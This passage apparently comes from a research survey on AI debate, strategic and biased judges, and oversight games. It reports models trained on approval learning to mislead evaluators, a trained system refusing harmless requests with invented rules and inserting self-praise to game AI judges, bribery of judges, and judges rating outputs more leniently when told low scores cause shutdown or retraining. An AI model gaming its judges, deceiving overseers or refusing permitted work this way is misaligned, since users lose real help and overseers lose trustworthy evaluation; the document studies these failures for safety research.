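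A strategic judge could also use the ranking. In the single-case version, the higher-ranked case comes from the better-supported economist four times in five, so the judge has no reason to abandon the rule afterwards. The announcement matters because the economists learn from it which arbitrary ranking to aim for.

If both debaters know each other's options, a more elaborate rule has a much smaller error. The judge highlights 0.45% of the possible submissions at random and favours them over the others. For each pair of highlighted submissions, the judge tosses a coin in advance to decide which one wins. The better-supported economist has about 162 highlighted submissions on average and their opponent has about 0.3, so the better-supported economist can almost always find one that beats everything the opponent has. Heckett and Conitzer show that the judge can be right at least 99.99% of the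 time. As the deserving side's advantage in options grows, the error falls faster than any power of that advantage. When debaters cannot see each other's options, no rule can guarantee an error below n/2m, where m is the number of options on the deserving side and n is the number on the other.

Giving the deserving side more arguments can even increase the error in this second setting. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, each debater has one move, and the deserving side's move always beats the opponent's. The judge can apply the ordinary rules and make no errors. If the deserving debater instead has all three moves, the moves available to that debater no longer reveal the opponent's move, and the error is at least 1/6 under any rule.

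Some good rules also leave the verdict partly to chance. In one game, a rule that sometimes decides by coin toss has an error of 5%, while no rule without coin tosses gets below 5.6%. A strategic judge would toss a coin only when both sides seemed equally deserving, so such rules may require the judge to commit in advance.

Finding the best rule can be hard. Checking the error of a given rule takes a reasonable amount of computation, but deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. The rule in the economists' example is a table of about 65 million rows and columns, and the debaters have to respond to it optimally. The method also assumes that the side that should win has many more valid arguments. It would favour a false claim over a true one if the false claim had more genuine supporting examples.

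### Who moves first

A designer who trains the judge also has to decide what the judge should learn against. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a game with one prover, which always argues for "yes", and one verifier, which wants the right answer. The researchers want a protocol that is complete, meaning some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one. Assuming such a protocol exists and the verifier can learn it, they compare every order in which the prover and verifier could choose their strategies and see the problem instance.

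| Who chooses a strategy first | When the problem appears | What the equilibria look like |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier chooses | Complete and sound protocols only |
| Both together | After both choose | These protocols, but also verifiers who ignore the prover |
| Prover | After both choose | The prover reveals nothing |
| Any order | Before the verifier chooses | The verifier may give the right answer to that problem without learning to check |

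A verifier who moves first can adopt the sound protocol, knowing that the prover's best response is to supply correct proofs. When both choose at the same time, neither can start using the protocol alone. A prover who moves first expects the verifier to make the best use of any information it receives, so the prover prefers to provide none.

That last result depends on how Anil and colleagues score the prover. The prover's loss is −log P, where P is the verifier's probability of "yes". If half of all claims are true and the prover reveals nothing, P is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If its messages move P to 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the average loss rises to 1.20.

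Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the result for verifiers who move first depends on tight restrictions on the strategies. Without them, an equilibrium may not be a valid protocol, and vice versa. They replace the average loss with the worst-case loss. Let W₁ be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and W₀ its highest error rate on any false claim. The verifier minimises W₁ + W₀ and the prover minimises W₁ − W₀. With these losses, if a valid protocol exists, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the verifier leads. A protocol is valid here if W₁ + W₀ < 1, which is a weaker requirement than the perfect protocol that Anil and colleagues assume.

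In training, commitment can mean that the verifier changes slowly. In the theory that Hammond and Adam-Day use, the prover learns much faster than the verifier, so it is always close to its best response. *Avoiding Obfuscation* recommends the same for its two debaters. Neither Hammond and Adam-Day nor Anil and colleagues fully followed this theory in their prover-verifier experiments. Anil and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria and, in one small task, updated the verifier five times for each prover update.

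They then tested whether the learned rule would still work if the verifier committed to it. In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in an image, but it could see only part of the image and relied on the prover to say where to look. The researchers froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it. All of the verifier's "yes" answers were still correct. When the researchers optimised the messages directly, 99% were correct. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim under the same attack. These tests can miss misleading messages that are hard to find.

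Hammond and Adam-Day tried a harder task, in which GPT-4o advised the weaker GPT-4o-mini on whether a program contained a bug. Their single-prover protocol improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of that gain may come from the training method, because a more stable method also made the lone verifier much more accurate. They didn't use the training methods designed for Stackelberg equilibria, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether moving first caused the improvement.

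### When the human is a player too

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) make the human a player who chooses at the same time as the AI, without committing to a rule in advance. At each step, an AI agent either acts ("play") or defers ("ask"), and the human either trusts or oversees. The human can replace the agent's action or shut it down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati contrast this with debate, where they describe the human as a passive judge.

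Their main theorem requires a potential game, in which a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. Each player's value is Φ plus a term that the player's own policy can't change:

V(AI) = Φ + U(human's policy), and V(human) = Φ + U(AI's policy)

If the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, Φ must rise, so the human can't be worse off as long as being asked less often doesn't reduce the human's own extra term. The inspection game has no such function because, from any cell of its table, one player can gain by switching, and these moves form a cycle. Φ would have to rise with every move and still return to its starting value.

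In most of the paper, the agent and the human share one reward, which makes the theorem trivial because their values are identical. The reward subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, the one with the least oversight is an equilibrium among safe policies. That leaves room for unsafe equilibria. Take the costs from their first experiment, a penalty of 50 and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and suppose that the agent's next action is certain to be unsafe unless the human intervenes. The shared payoffs for that step are:

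| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The agent playing and the human trusting is an equilibrium here because neither can prevent the accident alone, and raising the penalty doesn't change that. But the agent gains from asking as soon as the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, so a commitment to oversee even slightly more often than that would remove the bad equilibrium.

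In the experiments, the agent and the overseer learned to cooperate. In a grid world with lava, they started out asking and overseeing about half the time, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. In a test based on office and household tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. A language model played the human overseer, and the test was built so that a risky step always became safe if the agent asked and the overseer stepped in.

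The results therefore describe how two cooperative systems can learn when to use oversight, which is useful if accidents are the main concern. They don't show that a strategic human can control an agent that gains from cheating, since such an agent could never ask. Overman and Bayati allow the two rewards to differ slightly. If each differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, an agent that switches from asking to playing when it benefits can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this bound is 40, nearly as large as the penalty for a safety violation.

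## Judge bias and judge exploitation

A judge who follows a fixed rule will repeat any mistakes in that rule. If the judge puts too much trust in long answers, for example, that is a judge bias, and it exists even when every answer is the same length. Judge exploitation is a strategy that uses the bias, such as padding an answer because padding wins verdicts. A judge can have many biases that no system has found yet.

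### How training finds the errors

When developers train a system against a fixed judge, its reward is the probability of a favourable verdict. Let c be the share of its answers that are correct, and suppose the judge approves correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability e. The average reward is then

ca + (1 − c)e

Suppose a system gets 60% of its answers right (c), and the judge approves 90% of the right answers (a) and 30% of the wrong ones (e). The reward is then 0.66. The system could raise it to 0.78 by getting 80% of its answers right, or by presenting its wrong answers more persuasively, so that the judge approves 60% of them. Because both changes earn the same reward, training tends towards whichever is easier to learn. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Some wordings raise e by accident, training reinforces them, and they keep working because the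 judge never changes.

AI judges often make errors that reward wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, endorsements of wrong answers made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 conditions.

A strategic judge would stop trusting a tactic once it was as common in support of false claims as of true ones. But the judge has to know how common it is. In the earlier example, an argument that came up for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones became useless as evidence once debaters used it every time. A judge who thinks that only one debater in ten has learned the trick calculates

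(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.70

This judge reasons correctly from a wrong estimate of the debaters. It does little better than a fixed judge who stays at 75% even though the correct figure is now 50%.

### A judge who leans to one side

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who gets only the starting point wrong. If π̃ is the judge's mistaken distribution over worlds, the final belief in feature debate is

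f̃ = E_π̃[f(W) | revealed features]

Debates with independent evidence are the easiest case to work out, because the weights of the arguments add up in log odds (the natural logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false). Let p₀ be the correct starting point, b the bias, and E↑ and E↓ the total weights that the two sides can present in the time they have. The judge ends at

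p₀ + b + E↑ − E↓

Suppose the claim is true, p₀ is 0, and the debaters present all the evidence, which favours the claim by 1.5.

| Bias b | Judge's starting probability | Final log odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

A judge who has to pick a side still picks the right one with a bias of −1, but not with a bias of −2. If the judge reports a probability instead, even a bias of −1 makes the result less accurate. In feature debate with independent evidence, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to state the judge's final belief. With a bias of −1, both would answer 0.62 when the evidence supports 0.82. Debaters can exploit a bias simply by giving the answer the judge is inclined to accept, and neither gains by correcting it.

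More evidence can overcome a bias of this kind, because the evidence accumulates while the bias stays the same size. If each round adds 0.3 to the margin for the truth, seven rounds outweigh a bias of −2. If the evidence runs out at a total of 1.5, further rounds don't help. Kovařík and Carey point out that when debaters present their strongest arguments first, no later argument can weigh more than the last one, so a judge can tell when the losing side can no longer catch up. They propose this as a reason to end some debates early. The same limit gives the minimum number of arguments the losing side needs to catch up. If the truth is behind by 0.5 and its latest argument weighed 0.1, it needs at least five more arguments to tie.

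A wrong starting assumption can also make rare failures common. The judge who treated features as coin flips misjudged the three-part conjunction only in the one world in eight where all three parts were true. If each part is actually true nine times out of ten, all three are true 73% of the time, and the average error rises from 1/16 to 0.36.

### Tastes that either side can feed

A judge impressed by confidence or length creates a different problem, because debaters can always supply more of either. Suppose each debater has three turns. The side arguing for the truth has arguments of weight 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the other side has arguments of weight 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which again gives a margin of 1.5. A turn spent on confident assertion without evidence also moves this judge by g towards the speaker. Each debater fills its three turns with whichever arguments or assertions carry the most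 weight.

| Weight of bluster, g | Total for the truth | Total against it | Final probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.50 |

The two sides' bluster cancels out, but it takes the place of evidence. More turns don't restore that evidence, and with g at 0.6 the margin stays at 0.8 however long the debate runs. If g is 1 and only the liar blusters, the truth ends at 35%, so an honest debater has to bluster too. Pointing out that the opponent has offered no evidence wastes a turn unless the judge's rule gives weight to that complaint.

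The damage in this example comes from the limited number of turns. If a confident tone took up no space and both sides were equally good at it, its effects would cancel out and it would displace nothing. If the liar were better at it, the honest side could lose even with unlimited time.

A preference for the first answer is easier to deal with because the designer can prevent the debaters from controlling the order. Carro and colleagues showed their AI judges every debate in both orders so that neither position had an overall advantage.

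### Biased juries

The economists Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) concluded in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* that opposed lawyers can correct a biased jury, even if the jury mistakes the lawyers' selected evidence for a random sample. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, explains their model with a coin. The chance of heads, p, represents the defendant's true degree of liability, which both parties know and the jury has to estimate. Each party pays for every toss. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads, and the defendant shows only tails.

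A simplified version shows how the bias can disappear. Suppose the jury arrives with a prior belief worth α heads and β tails, as if it had already seen that many. If the plaintiff then shows h heads and the defendant shows t tails, the jury's estimate is

(α + h) / (α + h + β + t)

On average, a head costs the plaintiff 1/p tosses and a tail costs the defendant 1/(1 − p). Each party stops when another favourable result would cost more than it gains. One more head raises the estimate in proportion to β + t, and one more tail lowers it in proportion to α + h. At the point where both parties stop,

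(α + h) / (β + t) = p / (1 − p)

which makes the jury's estimate exactly p.

Suppose p is 0.6 and the amount in dispute equals the cost of 100 tosses. A neutral jury, with a prior of four heads and four tails, sees about 10.4 heads and 5.6 tails. A jury that favours the defendant, with a prior of two heads and six tails, sees about 12.4 heads and 3.6 tails. Both juries arrive at 0.6. With the biased jury, the plaintiff pays for 21 tosses instead of 17, and the defendant pays for fewer.

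Froeb and Kobayashi's result requires both parties to produce evidence. With a prior of four heads and twelve tails, the defendant in this example does best by showing nothing. The plaintiff shows about eleven heads, and the estimate ends at 0.55.

Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, raised two objections. People decide whether to sue, or to defend a case, with the jury in mind, so strong jury beliefs tend to lower the quality of the cases that reach trial. They also found that a different form of bias generally does affect the verdict. Botelho describes it as multiplicative, meaning that it distorts how much the evidence counts instead of adding to it. In the coin example, suppose the jury has no prior belief but counts each head as half a head. The parties still show heads and tails in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, and the jury's estimate is

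(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4) ≈ 0.43

Raising the stakes brings out more evidence but leaves the estimate at 0.43, because the jury discounts each new head in the same way.

The coin model also assumes that favourable evidence is easier to find for the side the truth favours. If both parties could produce favourable items with equal effort whatever p was, the same calculation would give an estimate of ½ in every case. The model is therefore encouraging for AI debate only to the extent that false claims are harder to support than true ones.

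Competition between parties can introduce a bias of its own. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) studies a court that chooses between two parties' interpretations of the evidence and cannot perfectly tell which is more likely to be right. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. In equilibrium, the court's decisions favour the party whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme. This bias fades as the evidence grows or the court gets better at comparing the interpretations. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares such contests with a neutral investigator who averages all the evidence. The parties have better information, but the investigator has no stake in the result, and neither system was better in every case.

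In all the jury models before Botelho's, the jury is a fixed judge. Botelho makes the court a player that can appoint its own expert and decide whether to rely on evidence from one party, both or neither. The court's prior beliefs still influence what the parties report and the trial's outcome. Making a judge strategic therefore doesn't remove a biased prior, because the judge chooses its best response given its beliefs.

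### When feedback makes errors persuasive

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval leads models to exploit human judges. They used two models of about seven billion parameters, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. They ran the question-answering experiment with two rewards. One came from a model that predicted how people would rate arguments about the passages. The other came from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems.

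For programming, the researchers first watched people check code and found that the checkers typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they based the training reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available. This measure had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

After training, evaluators judged answers from the original and the trained models. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

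| Training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. In the earlier formula, e rose while c hardly changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the approval rates for wrong answers only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort.

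A further comparison suggests that the judge's errors were the cause. When Wen and colleagues used the same training method but rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

When the original question-answering model was wrong, it often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its invented evidence looked more authoritative, its arguments were more consistent, and its fallacies were harder to see. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones. It had no access to the evaluators' tests, so it had learned something general about how people check programs.

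The evaluators in the experiment were close to a fixed judge. They didn't know whether an answer came from the original or the trained model, so they couldn't learn to distrust the trained model's style. A judge who knew might have become more sceptical, but a reliable warning could be hard to get. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on their own models, although it was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

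The result shows that this kind of exploitation can arise without anyone planning it. However, the models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger systems or to judges with more time.

### Judges with known beliefs

Debate experiments can test for judge bias more directly by recording what judges believe beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds with two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides, or with a single copy that argued for the right answer half the time. Participants could question the models in both setups.

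| Judges' beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups started with similar accuracy, so their general outlook can't have biased them much on these claims.

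The judges' confidence gives a better idea of the effect of a strong lean. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. One would expect this pattern if the arguments had to outweigh a stronger lean in more confident judges. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence group, but its advantage over debate was not significant either.

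In the same data, judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when an unopposed consultant argued for the wrong one.

Carro and colleagues chose topics where a false general belief would lead to a false specific one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to misjudge a question about how the US regulated them. About half of the participants began with the false general belief. Accuracy before the debate was below chance, so debate improved accuracy even though participants initially leaned toward the wrong answers. Participants who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the rest, which fits Rahman and colleagues' pattern but was not statistically significant.

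With AI judges, Carro and colleagues could assign the belief in a prompt. The results were less encouraging for some models:

| AI judge | Assigned belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | False | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had started with. The additive model can't produce this, because in that model the same arguments move every judge in the same direction. A judge that gives more weight to arguments for its own side would show this pattern, and such weighting is closer to the multiplicative bias that Farmer and Pecorino worried about. Another possible explanation is that some models followed the prompt's instruction to answer from the assigned point of view more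 closely than its instruction to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

These experiments measure how well an opposing debater corrects a judge's bias when nobody is trying to exploit it. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for assigned positions and never learned what the judge believed. A debater who can choose which claim to defend, like the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, can look for claims the judge is most likely to get wrong. The judge's average performance on assigned claims is weak evidence of how it would do on those.

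### What AI judges get wrong

Researchers can measure an AI judge's biases by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the verdict changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers reversed the verdict 32% of the time for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of the time for several versions of the stronger MiniMax. Adding the same harmless padding to answers exposed a bias towards length, which scored 0.55 for the small model and about 0.13 for MiniMax. The stronger judges were less biased, but their remaining bias is a stable error that a model could learn to exploit during training.

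Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When the jurors were copies of one model, the correlation between their errors was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 in a bank of ten judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

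n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives about 3.5 for these ten. Among highly accurate frontier models the correlation was 0.56, even though the models came from different companies. Ten judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than two independent ones. The most accurate majority votes came from mixing frontier models with open-weight ones.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but brought no significant gain for AI judges. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate among themselves, the minority tended to give in to the majority, and correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones. Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

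### An exploit that fooled other judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues studied what happens when developers train systems against such judges. They treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score straight away, while others reasoned at length first. The researchers then used the small judges to train other systems and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

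Most systems trained against the judges that didn't reason eventually earned the highest possible score from the judge they trained with, while their scores from the large model fell. A bigger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Detailed marking guidelines written by the large model and a penalty for drifting too far from the original system also failed to prevent it.

Systems trained against the reasoning judges seemed to do much better, because their scores from the large model rose as well. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. But one of these systems, based on Llama 3.1, had stopped doing the tasks. It cited invented rules to refuse harmless requests, inserted text that imitated the end of its answer, and then praised its own response. All 100 examples the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

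The same outputs also did well with a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a system's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama system scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of difficult general requests. A second version, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It used similar tactics and also added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. The systems based on Qwen models did not reach comparable benchmark scores when trained against the first type of judge.

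Checking a trained system with a second AI judge is therefore a weak safeguard if the two judges share the error. The small reasoning judges had learned from the large model's reasoning, which may explain why the exploit transferred so well between them. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the systems fooled only the judge used in their training. But learning from the large model's reasoning doesn't explain why the exploit also worked on GPT-4.1.

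A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The largest non-reasoning judge agreed with the large model slightly more than the smallest reasoning judge in the main comparison did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet only training against the reasoning judge produced systems that the large model rated highly. Ordinary answers include few like those a system produces after a thousand training steps of searching for the judge's errors.

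Liu and colleagues also tried to make the large model harder to fool. Early trials had produced outputs of this kind, so its instructions already warned against them, and the researchers added rules aimed at the specific tactics. The model still failed to recognise the tactics, so telling a judge about a tactic is not always enough to make it respond as a strategic judge would. People reading the transcripts did recognise them, though Wen and colleagues' evaluators show that human readers miss other kinds of exploitation. Kenton and colleagues saw some related tactics, including impersonation and claims that the judge was already convinced, when they trained a single system against a frozen judge.

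### Promises and threats

A debater might also win by bribing or threatening the judge, even if the judge makes no error about the question under debate. Suppose a judge values a correct verdict at 1 and thinks a claim is 62% likely to be true. Ruling for the claim has an expected value of 0.62 and ruling against it 0.38, so a bribe to rule against it works if its expected value is more than 0.24. A 1% chance of a benefit worth 30 correct verdicts is enough. A large enough promise can therefore work even if the judge barely believes it, and refuting the briber's arguments about the claim won't help much.

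Kovařík and Carey suggest letting the judge set aside suspicious debates, or holding a second debate about whether one side is arguing fairly. They warn that the second debate could be harder to judge than the first, and the same judge would be open to the same offers. A judge could instead commit to ruling against anyone who makes a promise or threat. Debaters would then have no reason to make one openly, but the judge would have to recognise disguised attempts and keep to the rule when an offer was tempting.

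## Telling which model fits a real judge

A judge's verdicts alone don't show whether the judge follows a fixed rule or pursues a goal, since a fixed rule can happen to be the best one for that goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes counting a system as an agent if it would adopt a different rule once its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to make a profit is an agent by this test, because it would change them if customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

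### A node for every rule

The test uses a mechanised graph, which gives every variable an extra node for its rule, the kind of node used in the test for s-reachability. An arrow from one of these nodes to another means that the second rule changes when the first does. In the job-market example, a strategic firm might stop hiring graduates if hard workers became rarer, so an arrow runs from the share of hard workers to the firm's hiring rule. The automated hiring program's rule has no such arrow.

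Hammond and colleagues distinguish changes that come before the players choose their rules from changes that come afterwards. Players can adapt to the first kind. With the second kind they keep the rule they have, even if it no longer makes sense. Only the first kind can reveal a player, so the judge has to know about the change. For a judge in a debate, the test goes as follows:

1. Record how often the judge approves each transcript in a set.
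2. Change how the debaters choose their arguments, or what follows from a verdict, and let the judge learn about it. Keep everything else the same.
3. Show the judge the same transcripts again. If the approval rates stay the same, the judge's rule doesn't depend on whatever changed.
4. If the rates do change, repeat the comparison with verdicts that have no effect. A judge who adapts only when verdicts matter is a player. If the judge still adapts, the rule depends on the setting for some other reason.

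Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 75% likely to be true and approves it. The experimenter then makes the judge's penalty for a wrong approval four times the penalty for a wrong rejection. Approval is now worthwhile only if the claim is more than 4/(4 + 1) = 80% likely to be true, so a judge who cares about the penalty will reject it. If the experimenter announces that all the verdicts will be discarded, the penalty no longer applies and the judge loses this reason to reject.

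A similar comparison shows what a player wants. The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse's best choice is to go right, which gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice usually reversed its steps, the mouse would choose left instead. But if it got the cheese equally often in either square, it would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it values its position only as a means to the cheese. An experimenter could likewise stop paying a judge for accuracy and see whether the judge still adapts to the debaters' habits.

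The method provably recovers the right diagram only under strong assumptions. Players must best-respond to every change and stick to the same choice when several are equally good, and experimenters must be able to replace any rule with any other. Real judges may adapt only partly, which would make them players but not fully strategic ones. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by letting the modeller specify how each player chooses, for example by accepting any rule close enough to the best one. Small reactions are also easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 60%, an experimenter needs about 390 separate verdicts under each condition.

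### Four judges

The frozen judge in the debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is a chance node within a run, but the researchers revised the judging procedure between runs. In early runs, Bob won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured, and the researchers then limited the length of critiques. Similarly, *Discovering Agents* counts the process that trained a system as an agent, but generally not the frozen system itself.

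Paid raters who follow written guidelines are harder to classify, because the answer depends on which variables the graph includes. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a thermometer that a factory builds from a blueprint. If the graph includes the blueprint, the blueprint is the decision, because the designer would redraw it to keep the readings correct. If the graph leaves it out, the thermometer itself looks like a decision. Similarly, if the graph includes the guidelines, the employer is the player and raters who apply them faithfully are chance nodes. If it leaves them out, the raters seem to respond to the debaters whenever the employer closes a loophole in the guidelines.

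Raters also have their own goals. Suppose a rater gets a bonus for agreeing with the majority, thinks an answer is only 30% likely to be right, and expects most of the others to approve it. The rater approves it too. If the employer starts paying the bonus for correct verdicts instead, the rater rejects the same answer. This rater is a strategic player whose goal is the bonus, not necessarily the truth.

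A judge that developers retrain between rounds is a chance node during each round. Because the debaters' behavior shapes the data it learns from, the judge is a decision node over several rounds, and its utility is whatever the training rewards.

A frozen model of human judgment can hide a similar dependence. *Discovering Agents* discusses a recommendation system that aims for clicks predicted by a model of the user. If developers built that model from past users' behaviour, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. The original diagram doesn't show this link, so the system appears to have no incentive to influence people's opinions. A reward model trained on human ratings links the raters to the system in training in the same way.

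The fourth judge is a user who learns from being misled. Suppose the user starts out trusting an assistant's confident answers as if nine out of ten earlier ones had been right. The developer then trains the assistant on user approval, after which only half of its confident answers are right. Once the user has learned the outcome of ten more answers, the estimate is

(9 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 70%

and it keeps falling. At some point the user stops relying on confident answers. But this works only if the mistakes come to light. A user who notices one mistake in five, and counts everything else as correct, still sees nine good answers out of ten and goes on trusting the assistant.

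The same person is therefore a chance node within one conversation and a player over several months. *Discovering Agents* makes this precise with repeated play. To test whether someone adapts, the experimenter keeps a change in place over many rounds and measures behaviour after learning has settled, because a change in a single round comes too late for anyone to adapt to it. Which description is more useful depends on how fast the other side learns. If the user finds out about one answer a week, reaching 70% takes ten weeks. A developer who retrains the assistant every week can update it ten times in that time, each time against a user who has barely changed.

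### The same judge in a different setting

Researchers who measure a judge's error rates on single answers and expect the same rates in a debate are assuming that the rest of the transcript makes no difference.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested this by keeping the answer the same and changing what else the judge could see. A small language model answered a question, read the views of six simulated peers and answered again. AI judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once by itself and once alongside the peers' views. The researchers modelled each judge's underlying score as

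α(θ − β) + γd

Here θ is the quality of the answer, α is how well the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and β is the judge's severity. The last term applies only when the judge sees the peers. The value of d is 1 if all six peers gave the right answer, −1 if they all gave the same wrong one, and 0 if they were evenly split. If d does not affect the judge, γ is zero.

No single correction would work for all six judges, because seeing correct or wrong peers shifted their ratings in different directions. On questions about common misconceptions, γ was 0.637 for Mistral-7B, so seeing six correct peers multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.9, and seeing six wrong ones divided the odds by the same amount. Ratings from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini moved in the opposite direction. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed on these questions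 but moved in the same direction as Mistral's on two other sets.

An uncertain judge can reasonably consult its peers' views, and the four smaller judges were often unsure. They rated correct answers 3.91 on average and wrong answers 2.32, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when they were shown the right answer. Still, it is hard to see how consulting peers could justify reactions in opposite directions. These judges remain chance nodes rather than players, because nothing about the consequences of their verdicts changed, but the nodes need an extra incoming arrow from the peers' views. Guerra and colleagues leave real debates with several rounds to future work.

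Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, came closer to the test for a decision node, because they changed what judges believed their verdicts would cause. Three AI judges rated the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, which differed by one sentence. On subtly harmful answers to one set of prompts, DeepSeek-R1-32B gave these results:

| What the judge was told | Answers rated unsafe |
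|---|---|
| Nothing about consequences | 33.1% |
| Low scores lead to retraining | 26.0% |
| Low scores lead to permanent shutdown | 30.8% |
| High scores lead to release to millions of users | 23.3% |

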